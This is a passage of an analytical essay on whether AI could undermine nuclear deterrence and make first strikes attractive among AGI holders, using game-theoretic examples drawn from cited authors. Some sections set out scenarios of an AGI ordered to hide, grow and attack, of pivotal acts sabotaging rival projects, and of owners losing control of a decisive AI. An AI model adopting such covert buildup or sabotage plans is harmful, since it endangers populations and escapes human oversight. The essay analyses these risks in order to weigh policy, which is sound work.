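To escape this constraint, the leader would have to defeat the rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. The leader could try to destroy the rival's weapons before they are launched, cut the communications that carry the launch order, or shoot down any missiles that are launched. Each method has to work almost perfectly unless another makes up for its failures. If a rival has 100 hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently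 of the rest, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. If the chance for each launcher is 99.9%, the chance of destroying them all rises to 90%.

Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons. Most academics think so, because even a handful of surviving warheads would cause a catastrophe. American policy has long aimed to limit the damage from retaliation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. If leaders think this way, AI could give a state more leverage well before it could disarm a rival completely.

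### Submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are the hardest targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and radar barely penetrates seawater. Winter-Levy says the submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Each can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attack that missed even one submarine could fail.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could create a "transparent ocean" by revealing where submarines are. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes what this might require. Radar satellites would look for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, and laser satellites would look below the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow whatever the satellites found. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar network in 2028. The rest of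 the system would take years to build, and some of it would have to operate in waters that rivals defend.

Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, is far more sceptical. Sanchez examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only using AI to analyse sounds from underwater microphones would improve detection. Sanchez expects even this improvement to be gradual, and considers a threat to missile submarines "highly unlikely" in the coming decades. By contrast, researchers led by Roger Bradbury at the Australian National University judged in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) that the submarines' advantages would probably disappear within about thirty years.

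Sanchez's study is newer and identifies which technologies fail, so it deserves more weight on known methods. It's weaker evidence about methods that a superintelligence might invent, but countries could respond to those. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move some of their submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, where enemy navies cannot follow.

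Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which AI may be better placed to find. American satellites and other sensors probably already collect more data than human analysts can study, and AI is good at sorting through such data. Netting over roads, decoy vehicles, and trucks that move faster or more often are cheap countermeasures. But Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that both countries keep these launchers in their garrisons in peacetime. An attacker that achieved complete surprise would hardly need to search for them, but even a little warning would make finding them much harder.

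### Missile defence

According to the same article by Pimpale, the United States currently has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If misses are independent, firing four at an incoming missile would stop it about 96% of the time. Russia and China each have hundreds of missiles, but just eleven would use up the entire stock, with a 37% chance that at least one got through.

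Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles earlier, while their engines are still burning and before they release warheads and decoys. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) calculates how many interceptors the current American programme, Golden Dome, might need. Because interceptors circle the Earth, only a small fraction are close enough to reach a missile when it takes off. Russia's Topol missile burns for about 186 seconds. If the defender needs 45 seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor, the interceptor has 141 seconds to reach the missile. At 4 kilometres per second, it can travel about 560 kilometres in that time.

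Better software could shorten the delay. With a delay of 15 seconds, the interceptor's reach would grow to about 680 kilometres. But the physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that an adversary could build missiles that burn for only 100 seconds. The reach against those missiles would drop to 340 kilometres even with the shorter delay, and the defender would need many more interceptors.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a space-based missile defence would need between several thousand and tens of thousands of interceptors, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. About a fifth of them would fail or fall out of orbit each year. Rivals would see the launches and could respond with decoys or faster-burning missiles. They could also bypass missile defence, as Russia is trying to do with Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

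### Attacks on command networks

A lead of months is most likely to matter through cyberattacks, because they need no new factories. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, and some countries' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. States also keep critical computers disconnected from outside networks (air-gapped). Weisiger writes that AGI would have no reliable way around this. That may be too confident, since the Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control computers were not connected to the internet. States also cannot isolate everything, because submarines and mobile launchers have to receive orders.

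The harder problem for the attacker is knowing whether the attack will work. The attacker would probably have to get into the network well in advance and stay undetected. It could not test its software on the real target without appearing to start a nuclear war, so it would have to test it on a model based on incomplete intelligence. The damage would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons themselves before the defender recovered.

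Some states have prepared for the loss of their command systems. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. A state that automated these decisions would be harder to disarm and more likely to start a nuclear war by mistake.

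### Could AI make the hardware cheap?

Finding submarines and intercepting missiles both require a lot of hardware, and Pimpale's main argument is that AI could make that hardware affordable. By the mid-2030s, AI might cut the leader's cost of developing and making military equipment tenfold, while its rival's costs stayed the same. The leader could then build satellites, drones and interceptors faster than the rival could afford to counter them.

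Pimpale supports this with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by roughly half to two thirds. For a tenfold reduction, the remaining costs, such as materials, welding and launch operations, would also have to fall to between a fifth and a third of their current level. Some of them could. For example, a device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the maker has to recover its design and testing costs from a small number of sales.

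Pimpale's illustration depends on an even larger saving. A missile costs $1 million, and AI cuts the price of the interceptor that stops it a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the two equally expensive, and the missile's owner could add cheap decoys. A leader with a much larger economy might still win at equal prices, but it would be relying on its wealth as much as on its AI.

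Defenders have slow production lines too. American shipyards began building the first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expect to finish it in 2031, and the navy plans to keep the class until late this century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that if AI greatly accelerates science, an adversary might find ways to defeat such systems faster than their owner can modify them. But a leader in AI would face similar delays if it had to build its own fleet or satellite network to exploit a discovery, so the most dangerous discoveries are those that work with equipment it already has.

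### Would the rival notice in time?

Winter-Levy argues that the outcome depends on whether AI turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. States have sometimes adapted too slowly. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, so the US Navy was often good at tracking them, though never good enough to make a disarming attack possible.

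A rival would notice thousands of interceptors going into orbit, but might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing intelligence it was already collecting. A very rapid improvement in AI could therefore leave the rival exposed without it knowing.

To coerce its rival, though, the leader would have to reveal this advantage, and the rival might then move its launchers or repair its networks. A hidden capability is thus more useful for a surprise attack than for blackmail.

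Few governments would want to take that risk. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system knows for certain where all of China's nuclear weapons are, and doubts that the president would simply believe it. The leading country could gain some confidence by tracking its own submarines, or by quietly following its rival's for months. But it could not rehearse the attack, in which thousands of steps would have to succeed within minutes or hours.

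### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest thing to a historical test is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. The United States had recently used atomic bombs, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. According to Winter-Levy, American leaders thought the public would not tolerate such an attack, and they did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor. The monopoly also did not prevent the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

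So a state can have a large and obvious lead, expect to lose it, and still let its rival catch up. But the American nuclear lead was less useful than it looks, because the United States had few bombs at first and had to deliver them by aircraft. An attack would probably have begun a long war instead of ending one quickly.

A country that leads in AI might also have less violent options. If it could delay a rival's AI programme by damaging computers, its leaders would need far less resolve than American leaders would have needed to destroy Soviet cities. Pimpale suggests that more accurate missiles with much smaller warheads could reduce the deaths in a disarming nuclear attack from millions to tens of thousands. This would weaken one of the main reasons for restraint, though the attacker would still have to trust that no submarine had escaped.

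### One kind of discovery, two companies

Recent work on cryptography shows how AI can produce strategically valuable knowledge without new hardware. On December 2, 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

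Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. Both companies reported the weaknesses to the government and are withholding their methods. If only one state knew of a serious weakness like these, it might be able to read its rivals' secrets, and it would have a strong reason not to disclose the weakness.

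In this case, neither company was alone for long. Both made their discoveries "in recent months", though they have not published the exact dates or said whether they found the same weaknesses. Both were probably far ahead of the public, with a much smaller gap between them. This is modest evidence about rivalry between states, because the two companies work in the same country, draw on much the same research and hire from much the same pool of people. It does not show how far a Chinese laboratory is from similar discoveries.

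Defenders were also fortunate that new encryption standards without these weaknesses already existed. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems, even after speeding up work they had planned for several years out. If AI found a weakness in encryption that had no ready replacement, a lead of a few months could be worth far more, because rivals might learn of the danger quickly and still take years to remove it.

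## Why might the first to attack win, and why would more holders make that worse?

Nuclear weapons protect a state mainly against attacks it can trace. They would offer less protection in a world where many states, companies and groups control AGIs of similar ability. The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that hacking, sabotage and assassination can remain covert, which weakens any threat to retaliate. Some writers expect that attacking first would matter more in such a world than having the best AI.

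### Herd's argument

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd assumes that developers have learned to make AGI do what they intend. Herd expects them to build AGI that follows their orders rather than AGI that acts for humanity as a whole. Obedience is probably easier to engineer, and people who run AGI projects tend to like power and to prefer their own values to everyone else's.

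The first holder could then use its AGI for a pivotal act, stopping all other AGI projects by force. Herd doubts it will. If AI improves over years rather than days, the first AGI will have no miraculous weapon. Its owner would have to hack rival projects to sabotage them, then watch the whole world for new ones. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and the people in charge may not have the nerve. Herd thinks a government would be more willing to try than a company, but also more likely to provoke a nuclear response.

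If nobody acts, the number of AGI holders grows, and their systems become able to improve themselves without human help. Sooner or later, somebody orders an AGI to hide, build up its strength and attack. Herd calls this a one-time prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the others, whatever the others do, but if everyone betrays, they all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. People who meet repeatedly can often escape the dilemma because they can punish a betrayal the next time, but a holder that has lost everything in an attack can't punish the attacker.

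### What would make a first attack work

Eli Tyre argues in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* that this reasoning holds only if attack is easier than defence or superior intelligence matters more than superior resources. The means of attack must also be cheap or easy to hide.

The more familiar factor is the offence-defence balance. Nuclear weapons strongly favour attack because nobody can reliably stop them, so states rely on the threat of retaliation instead of defence. Where defence is easier, a holder can spend on protecting itself and has much less reason to attack early.

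To explain the trade-off between intelligence and resources, Tyre imagines two AIs that each command a fleet of drones, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one would need to win. If it needs only a few, a large group of slightly weaker AIs could restrain a stronger one. If it needs thousands, being slightly behind could be fatal even for a holder with far more resources.

The world has managed nuclear weapons because they are neither cheap nor easy to hide. They favour attack, but making them takes scarce uranium and a long, expensive development effort, so governments can notice a weapons programme and put pressure on it. Governments would have far less chance of enforcing a ban on something equally destructive that a few people could make unnoticed.

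Tyre thinks these conditions will probably hold because attackers choose where to fight and need only one weak point, so defenders have to be safe on every front. If there are ten possible kinds of attack, and each has an independent 10% chance of being unstoppable, there is a 65% chance that defenders cannot stop at least one of them. An AI that is cleverer but poorer than its rivals would likewise look for a field where cleverness decides the outcome.

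The balance also changes with technology. Tyre recalls that infantry phalanxes dominated war until the stirrup made mounted knights more effective, and that knights dominated until longbows and firearms arrived. If AI speeds up research, such reversals might come within months, and a world that was safe with one generation of AI might not be safe with the next.

### How often does attack have such an advantage?

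Tyre reports a reader's objections to this argument. Russia had many ways to attack Ukraine, yet failed to conquer it. German submarines did enormous damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but success in one theatre didn't win the war. Few weapons have favoured attack very strongly, and nuclear weapons may be the only ones that gave the attacker an advantage across a whole war.

Tyre is unsure what to make of this and suggests two explanations. Most aggressors want their victims' land or wealth, so they don't use every means of destruction they have. Russia could destroy Ukraine with nuclear weapons if destruction were all it wanted. People may also mostly remember wars in which neither side had a great advantage, because very unequal conflicts end quickly or never start.

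The objection still weakens the case considerably. Only attacks that settle the whole conflict should count as weak points, and these are much rarer than attacks that win a battle. If each of the ten has a 1% chance of being decisive instead of 10%, the chance that at least one is decisive falls from 65% to about 10%. The first explanation also supports Herd's argument less than it might seem. A holder that wants to rule the world needs most of it to survive, so the easiest attacks to carry out may be useless to everyone except the few who want destruction for its own sake.

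Some writers doubt that a general offense-defense balance exists, and the essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* treats belief in one as the most important misconception in the debate. Even within cyber conflict, the evidence is mixed. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* argues that AI will help attackers at first and defenders in the long run.

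That pattern fits much of military history. Tyre notes that cannon dominated naval warfare until ironclad ships arrived, and that submarines preyed on merchant shipping until convoys defeated them. The danger would then be greatest soon after each advance, before defenders had adapted. Tyre speculates that superintelligences might work out the whole sequence of weapons and countermeasures in advance and build only the weapons that have no countermeasure.

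### Hiding and growing

Herd's attacker gets ahead by building up in secret, using machines that make more machines, so it doesn't need to start out stronger than everyone else. One reader replied that everyone else would have AGI too, and far more resources to begin with. If they can grow as fast as the attacker, the balance between them need not change.

An attacker that starts with 1% of its rivals' capacity never catches up if both sides grow at the same rate. But if the attacker doubles its capacity every month while its rivals take a year to double theirs, it overtakes them in just over seven months.

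Herd expects such a difference because holders with the same technology will still behave differently. The most ruthless would be the first to put everything into growth and weapons, while others would hesitate to turn the Earth, or even the Moon, over to military industry. Herd also thinks attackers have a physical advantage, since it is easier to release a lot of energy than to build something that can withstand it. But Herd concedes that the dynamics are complex and that "the reality is unknown".

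Hiding would be difficult at first. Another reader observed that a self-improving AGI would need either a large cluster of commercial chips, which is hard to conceal, or extremely precise manufacturing. Herd agreed that the scenario requires AI that can do without people entirely, including robots roughly as capable as human workers, and expected such robots to be on the market within ten years.

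Before then, AGI development may be easiest to hide in an ordinary data centre. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), governments can verify and trace nuclear weapons, but AGI development inside commercial clouds is extremely difficult to monitor. A government would probably notice a new army of robots, but it might not know what a company's computers were working on.

*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) distinguishes a rapid "blitz" that exploits existing vulnerabilities from a slow takeover, in which AI becomes part of systems before turning against them. Neither requires hidden factories, so a blitz could come earlier than the attack Herd describes, but it would be limited to the weaknesses the attacker found.

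### When does attacking pay?

A simple example shows how much the decision to attack depends on the odds of success. Two holders each decide whether to attack. Winning is worth 100 to either of them, and continued peace is worth 60. Launching a failed attack is worth -100, as is being attacked. A holder that decides to attack strikes before its rival can act.

If a first attack succeeds 90% of the time, its average value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. This is more than the 60 from peace, so attacking is the better choice even against a rival that would never attack. In this case, the holders do face the prisoner's dilemma that Herd describes. If both try to attack and each has an even chance of being first, the average result for each is (80 − 100) / 2 = −10, although both could have had 60.

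If a first attack succeeds only 60% of the time, its average value is 20. A holder that trusts its rival should therefore keep the peace. But if the rival has a probability *p* of attacking first, the value of waiting is

60(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 60 − 160*p*

This drops below 20 when *p* is more than 25%, so even a holder that would much prefer peace should attack if it believes the chance that its rival will attack is higher than that.

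| Chance that a first attack succeeds | Average value of attacking | Attacking pays if the rival's chance of attacking first is above |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 0% (it always pays) |
| 80% | 60 | 0% |
| 70% | 40 | 12.5% |
| 60% | 20 | 25% |
| 50% | 0 | 37.5% |
| 30% | −40 | 62.5% |

Good advice could help in some of these cases. One of Herd's readers expected each holder's AGI to warn its owner if treating the situation as winner-takes-all would lead to disaster and cooperation would work better. At 60%, such warnings might keep the peace, because each AGI could truthfully say that attacking a peaceful rival is a mistake. But at 90%, an AGI that cared only about its owner's interests would recommend attacking.

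Making peace more valuable helps in both cases. If peace were worth 90 instead of 60, attacking a peaceful rival would no longer be worthwhile even at 90% odds. At 60% odds, attacking would make sense only if the rival's chance of attacking exceeded 37%, up from 25%. Another reader suggested raising the value of peace through an agreement to share the new wealth AI creates. Herd thought such a scheme might stabilise relations among a few holders, but not if AGI reached "teenagers and other malcontents", who often attack for irrational reasons.

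Making war more destructive has a more mixed effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a standard model of a nuclear standoff, in which the threshold for a first strike rises with the destruction that war would cause, and rises further if the victim can retaliate. The example is similar. If a failed attack and being attacked are each valued at −1,000, attacking has an expected value of −10 even with a 90% chance of success, so a holder would not attack a rival it trusted. But it should still attack if it thinks its rival is more than about 7% likely to attack, because waiting has also become more dangerous.

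The paper's model of an AGI race includes no threat of retaliation because it assumes the winner would dominate the loser in every domain. That assumption is doubtful if the loser is a state with nuclear submarines. It is more plausible if the loser is a company, or a country with no nuclear weapons and no ally willing to use them on its behalf.

### The fear of being second

The 25% threshold also makes each side's chance of attacking depend on what it expects the other to do. During the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) whether two rational opponents could reason their way into a war that neither wanted.

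In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Each may shoot in self-defence against someone who is also only acting in self-defence.

Schelling found that a small suspicion on each side doesn't feed on itself and become a large one if both sides are rational and each knows how likely the other is to attack without good reason, whether through madness, a mistake or a hidden preference for war. In his main example, an attack on a peaceful opponent is worth half as much as peace, and striking first is justified only if that likelihood is above 50%. If it is 20% for each side, both can see that this is too low to justify striking first,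 and each knows that the other can see it, so the fear adds nothing to the original risk.

If one side's chance of an unprovoked attack is above the threshold, say 80%, the other side should strike first, even if its own chance of an unprovoked attack was only 20%. The first side knows this and will try to strike sooner, so war becomes certain. With the 25% threshold from the example above, a rise from 24% to 26% in one holder's chance of attacking would turn an uneasy peace into certain war.

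The gradual spiral returns if people act out of nervousness rather than calculation. The householder's fear makes the burglar more nervous, which frightens the householder more, and each step makes a shot more likely. Schelling noted that a group can behave like this even if all its members are rational. This can happen when members vote on whether to attack, each has a different threshold for voting yes, and chance affects who turns up. As the threat grows, the probability of a majority for war then rises steadily.

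AI could make both problems worse, because rivals would find it hard to judge each other's strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count aircraft or missiles. A state might also enter a crisis without knowing that its opponent had already broken into its networks. Both sides could then overestimate their chances. In the example, two holders whose attacks would succeed 60% of the time would both attack if each believed its own chance of success was 90%.

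Mueller argues that beliefs about AGI matter as much to stability as what it can do. Even if nobody can build an AI that disarms a nuclear rival, fear of one could lead to war. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed makes companies and governments careless.

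Schelling's analysis supports openness more than speed, but only under some conditions. Openness calms rivals if it shows them that neither has much reason to attack, but it can start a war that uncertainty might have delayed if it shows that one of them is above the threshold for attacking.

Schelling also found that a holder can gain by visibly weakening its own ability to attack. He compared two distrustful business partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for them, because otherwise they can't do business. In the example, a holder that cut its own chance of a successful attack from 60% to 30% would have no reason to strike out of fear unless its rival's chance of attacking exceeded 62.5%. The rival would then have less reason to strike first, because it would have less to fear. With AI, it is hard for a holder to prove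 that it has given up the ability to attack, because software is easy to copy and hide.

### The effect of numbers

So far there have been only two holders. Each additional one brings another chance that somebody attacks, whether out of ambition, fear or error. If each of *n* holders has an independent 1% chance of attacking in any given year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

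That is 5% with five holders and 63% with a hundred. Over ten years, the risk grows to about 39% with five holders, and an attack is practically certain with a hundred.

Having more holders can also increase fear. With thirty holders, each faces a just over 25% chance that at least one of the other 29 will attack within the year. If attacking first had a 60% chance of success, that risk would be enough to make a peaceful holder consider it.

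It would then have to defeat 29 opponents, however, so larger numbers can also protect everyone. If a holder has a 90% chance of defeating a single rival, attacking is its better option. If it must defeat four rivals, and its chance against each is an independent 90%, its chance of defeating them all is only 66%. It should then attack only if it sees more than about an 18% chance that somebody will attack it first. If the survivors join forces, the attacker's odds are even worse.

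This protection depends on the rivals having different weaknesses. If they all use copies of the same model or the same security software, one flaw could expose all of them, and four rivals would be no harder to defeat than one. Proliferation is therefore more dangerous in this respect when rivals copy an existing system than when they develop their own independently.

The attacks may not be independent either. If a hundred holders would attack only in the same worldwide crisis, the yearly chance of an attack would be 1% rather than 63%, but they would all attack at once. Real holders would fall between these extremes, since they would react to some of the same events and to one another. So the simple formula probably overstates how often attacks would happen and understates how many might happen together.

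### What the nuclear record shows

Nuclear weapons are the best available check on the assumed 1%. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) points out that only nine states have them and that nobody has used one in war since 1945.

The nuclear states have together possessed their weapons for roughly 500 years, counting from the approximate date each acquired them. If each state had an independent 1% risk of attacking each year, the chance of no attack in that time would be less than 1%. Even with a 0.6% risk, the chance would be only 5%. On this evidence, the nuclear states have probably been considerably less likely to attack than the example assumes.

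The evidence is weaker than 500 years of experience would suggest, because much of it comes from the same few rivalries. Some of the peace may also have been luck. Bostrom writes that opened archives have revealed many incidents that seem to have brought the world close to nuclear war, though scholars dispute how close. Herd mentions two occasions when protocol called for firing nuclear weapons and the person responsible refused. Hindsight is also biased, because an all-out nuclear war would have killed the people best placed to discuss it. But a smaller nuclear war would have left plenty of witnesses, and there hasn't been one.

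The risk has also changed over time. Until both superpowers had a reasonably secure second strike in the mid-1960s, American war plans leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis. The low average risk since 1945 is therefore partly due to a technology that made waiting safe, and holders of AGI can't count on having an equivalent.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it a statistical near-certainty that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. This would be true if the yearly risk stayed constant. Even at a yearly risk of 0.1% per state, nine states would have about a 59% chance of at least one attack within a century, rising towards 100% after that. But if that risk halved every decade, the chance of there ever being an attack would be only about 16%. A small number of holders could therefore stay safe permanently, but only if they kept making an attack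 less likely.

The assumption that every holder is equally dangerous is even less realistic. If nine cautious governments each have a 0.1% yearly chance of attacking, their combined risk is 0.9%. Adding one reckless holder with a 10% chance raises it to almost 11%. An average risk is therefore a poor guide to what will happen as the technology spreads, because the most dangerous holders may get it last.

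### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition that has to change is what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features:

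- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems when countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Two of Bostrom's types of vulnerability match the two halves of Herd's argument. In the "easy nukes" type, mass destruction becomes easy enough for many people to cause. He imagines a world where a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make a nuclear bomb. Almost nobody would want to destroy a city, but among millions of people somebody would. The ease and the scale of the harm both matter. A weapon that five people need a year to build might be survivable if it destroys one city, but not if it kills billions.

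In the "safe first strike" type, only a few powerful actors have the means to attack, and they have strong reasons to do so. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. The side that struck first would have survived, or at least believed it would, so ordinary leaders might have started a war out of fear.

Limiting the number of holders protects far more against the rare actor who would attack without provocation than against ordinary holders tempted by the advantage of striking first. If only one actor in a million would start a war unprovoked, cutting the number of holders from thousands to nine removes nearly all of that danger. But if a first attack succeeds 90% of the time, two ordinary holders are enough for disaster. They would need some way to make attacking less rewarding or to bind themselves not to attack.

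Fearon doubts that AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear state. He expects AGI to create the first problem more than the second, by putting weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. If he is right, the case for restricting access is strongest for small and reckless holders and weaker for established nuclear powers.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His main remedies, much stronger policing and global governance, have their own dangers, including the concentration of power.

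### Why not stop everyone else early?

Herd still has to explain why the first holder wouldn't attack before it had any rivals, if first attacks win so easily. A first attack that gave the winner lasting control would amount to a pivotal act. If no attack could give lasting control, a later attacker's victory would also be temporary, because others could build AGI again.

Herd accepts that both require the same abilities, but replies that the first people to have them may not be the first to use them. Ethical leaders will hesitate to risk mass destruction, even for a good end, and a good person wouldn't start by ordering an AGI to hide and build an army. As AGI spreads, it eventually reaches somebody without these qualms, so the least scrupulous holder tends to move first and control the future.

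In the earlier example, suppose the original leader has a 90% chance of success but dislikes the harm so much that victory is worth only 50 to it. Attacking is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35, so it prefers peace, which is worth 60. A later holder that values victory at the full 100 would attack at the same odds.

But a later holder would probably have worse odds than the leader did, because it has several rivals with AGI and the leader had none. If that reduces its chance of success to 60%, attacking is worth only 20, and even an unscrupulous holder should wait unless it fears an attack or has little to lose from giving up peace. Herd's reply therefore works only if attacking remains easy among equals, if somebody can get far ahead in secret, or if there are so many holders that one of them is desperate or irrational. The last condition is a good reason to worry about a hundred holders,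 but a much weaker reason to worry about five.

After discussing the post with readers, Herd came to expect that the first groups with AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act, even if it is risky. One reader thought this unlikely because breaking into other countries' computers and destroying property is illegal, AI companies mostly obey the law, and there was no sign that any of them was planning to do this. The reader thought a government was more likely to try, but far from certain to.

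Andrew Critch argued against even planning a pivotal act in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). A company with such a plan would have to recruit people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. These recruits would work badly with outsiders and come to distrust one another as the company grew. Once they had a powerful AGI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Rival developers would hear of the plan from departing staff, fear for their own safety, and take greater risks to get ahead.

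Critch accepts that the world may need ways to shut down dangerous AI projects in an emergency, but thinks AI companies should not prepare them. A company that developed surprising capabilities could demonstrate them to influential outsiders and help them regulate everyone, including itself. Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar on a small scale in 2026, when they told the US government about weaknesses they had found in encryption. One reader objected that people who favour a pivotal act do so because they expect governments not to listen, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another asked why anyone should assume that attack has such a large advantage, or that deterrence and cooperation would fail.

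Critch predicts the same fear that Schelling analysed. If a developer's rivals learn that it is considering a pivotal act, they will think it more likely to attack them. With the numbers used here, they would have reason to strike first once they put the chance of an attack above 25%, even if the developer would have decided against attacking in the end.

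## Does a decisive prize make it rational to race or to sabotage rivals?

If the first state to control AGI could dominate all the others, every state able to build it would have a reason to hurry, and any that fell behind would have a reason to stop the leader. Whether either course is rational depends largely on the value of finishing second and on what each government expects the others to do.

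### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say the case for it rests on four assumptions: developers can build AGI soon; whoever controls it while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage; a country's security depends on who gains that advantage; and at least one other country is racing or probably will.

If all four are true, somebody will dominate, and most people would rather it be a state they trust than a hostile one. American supporters of racing usually fear that an authoritarian winner, above all China, would make its rule permanent and spread it abroad. Amodei therefore wanted a coalition of democracies to gain military superiority through AI and keep it, in an "eternal 1991".

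Aschenbrenner added that only a leader is in a position to be cautious or to impose caution on others. In his plan, the United States would "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage. It would then negotiate from strength and oversee an international safety regime. A country in second place would fall further behind if it slowed down, and nobody would have to accept its rules.

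Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with a prisoner's dilemma. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0).

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the main premises of this case but argue that they make racing self-defeating. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and well informed and care most about their own survival. Because these assumptions apply to China as well as the United States, the Chinese government would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was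 finished. It might judge a limited cyber or conventional attack less dangerous than waiting.

Katzke and Futerman find fault with all three ways the United States could escape this danger. If China did not realise what superintelligence could do, there would be no Chinese project to race against. The American project would be hard to keep secret because it would need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity. If China held off because it expected to win, the race would be so close that the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

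Better security doesn't solve the problem either. Without it, a rival can keep up by stealing the leader's work, but blocking the theft gives the rival more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive prize makes losing control of the AI both worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat whoever owns it. A lead is most likely to be decisive if capability rises too fast for rivals to follow, which would also leave little time to develop ways to control the new systems.

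These two dangers partly trade off against each other. A sudden jump in capability is harder to control but gives rivals less warning and time to attack, while a gradual rise gives both rivals and safety researchers more time. A race is therefore unlikely to bring both dangers at their worst. The argument also has little force against people who want to stay ahead in AI for ordinary commercial or military reasons and don't expect anyone to dominate.

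Katzke and Futerman think racing is so dangerous that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 2, a mutual race is worth 1, and being the only one to hold back is worth 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same.

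That low threshold depends on assuming that winning alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival's restraint. If it were worth 11, the prisoner's dilemma would return. So the dispute is mainly about whether winning alone would leave a state better off than mutual restraint, after allowing for the risks of war and losing control.

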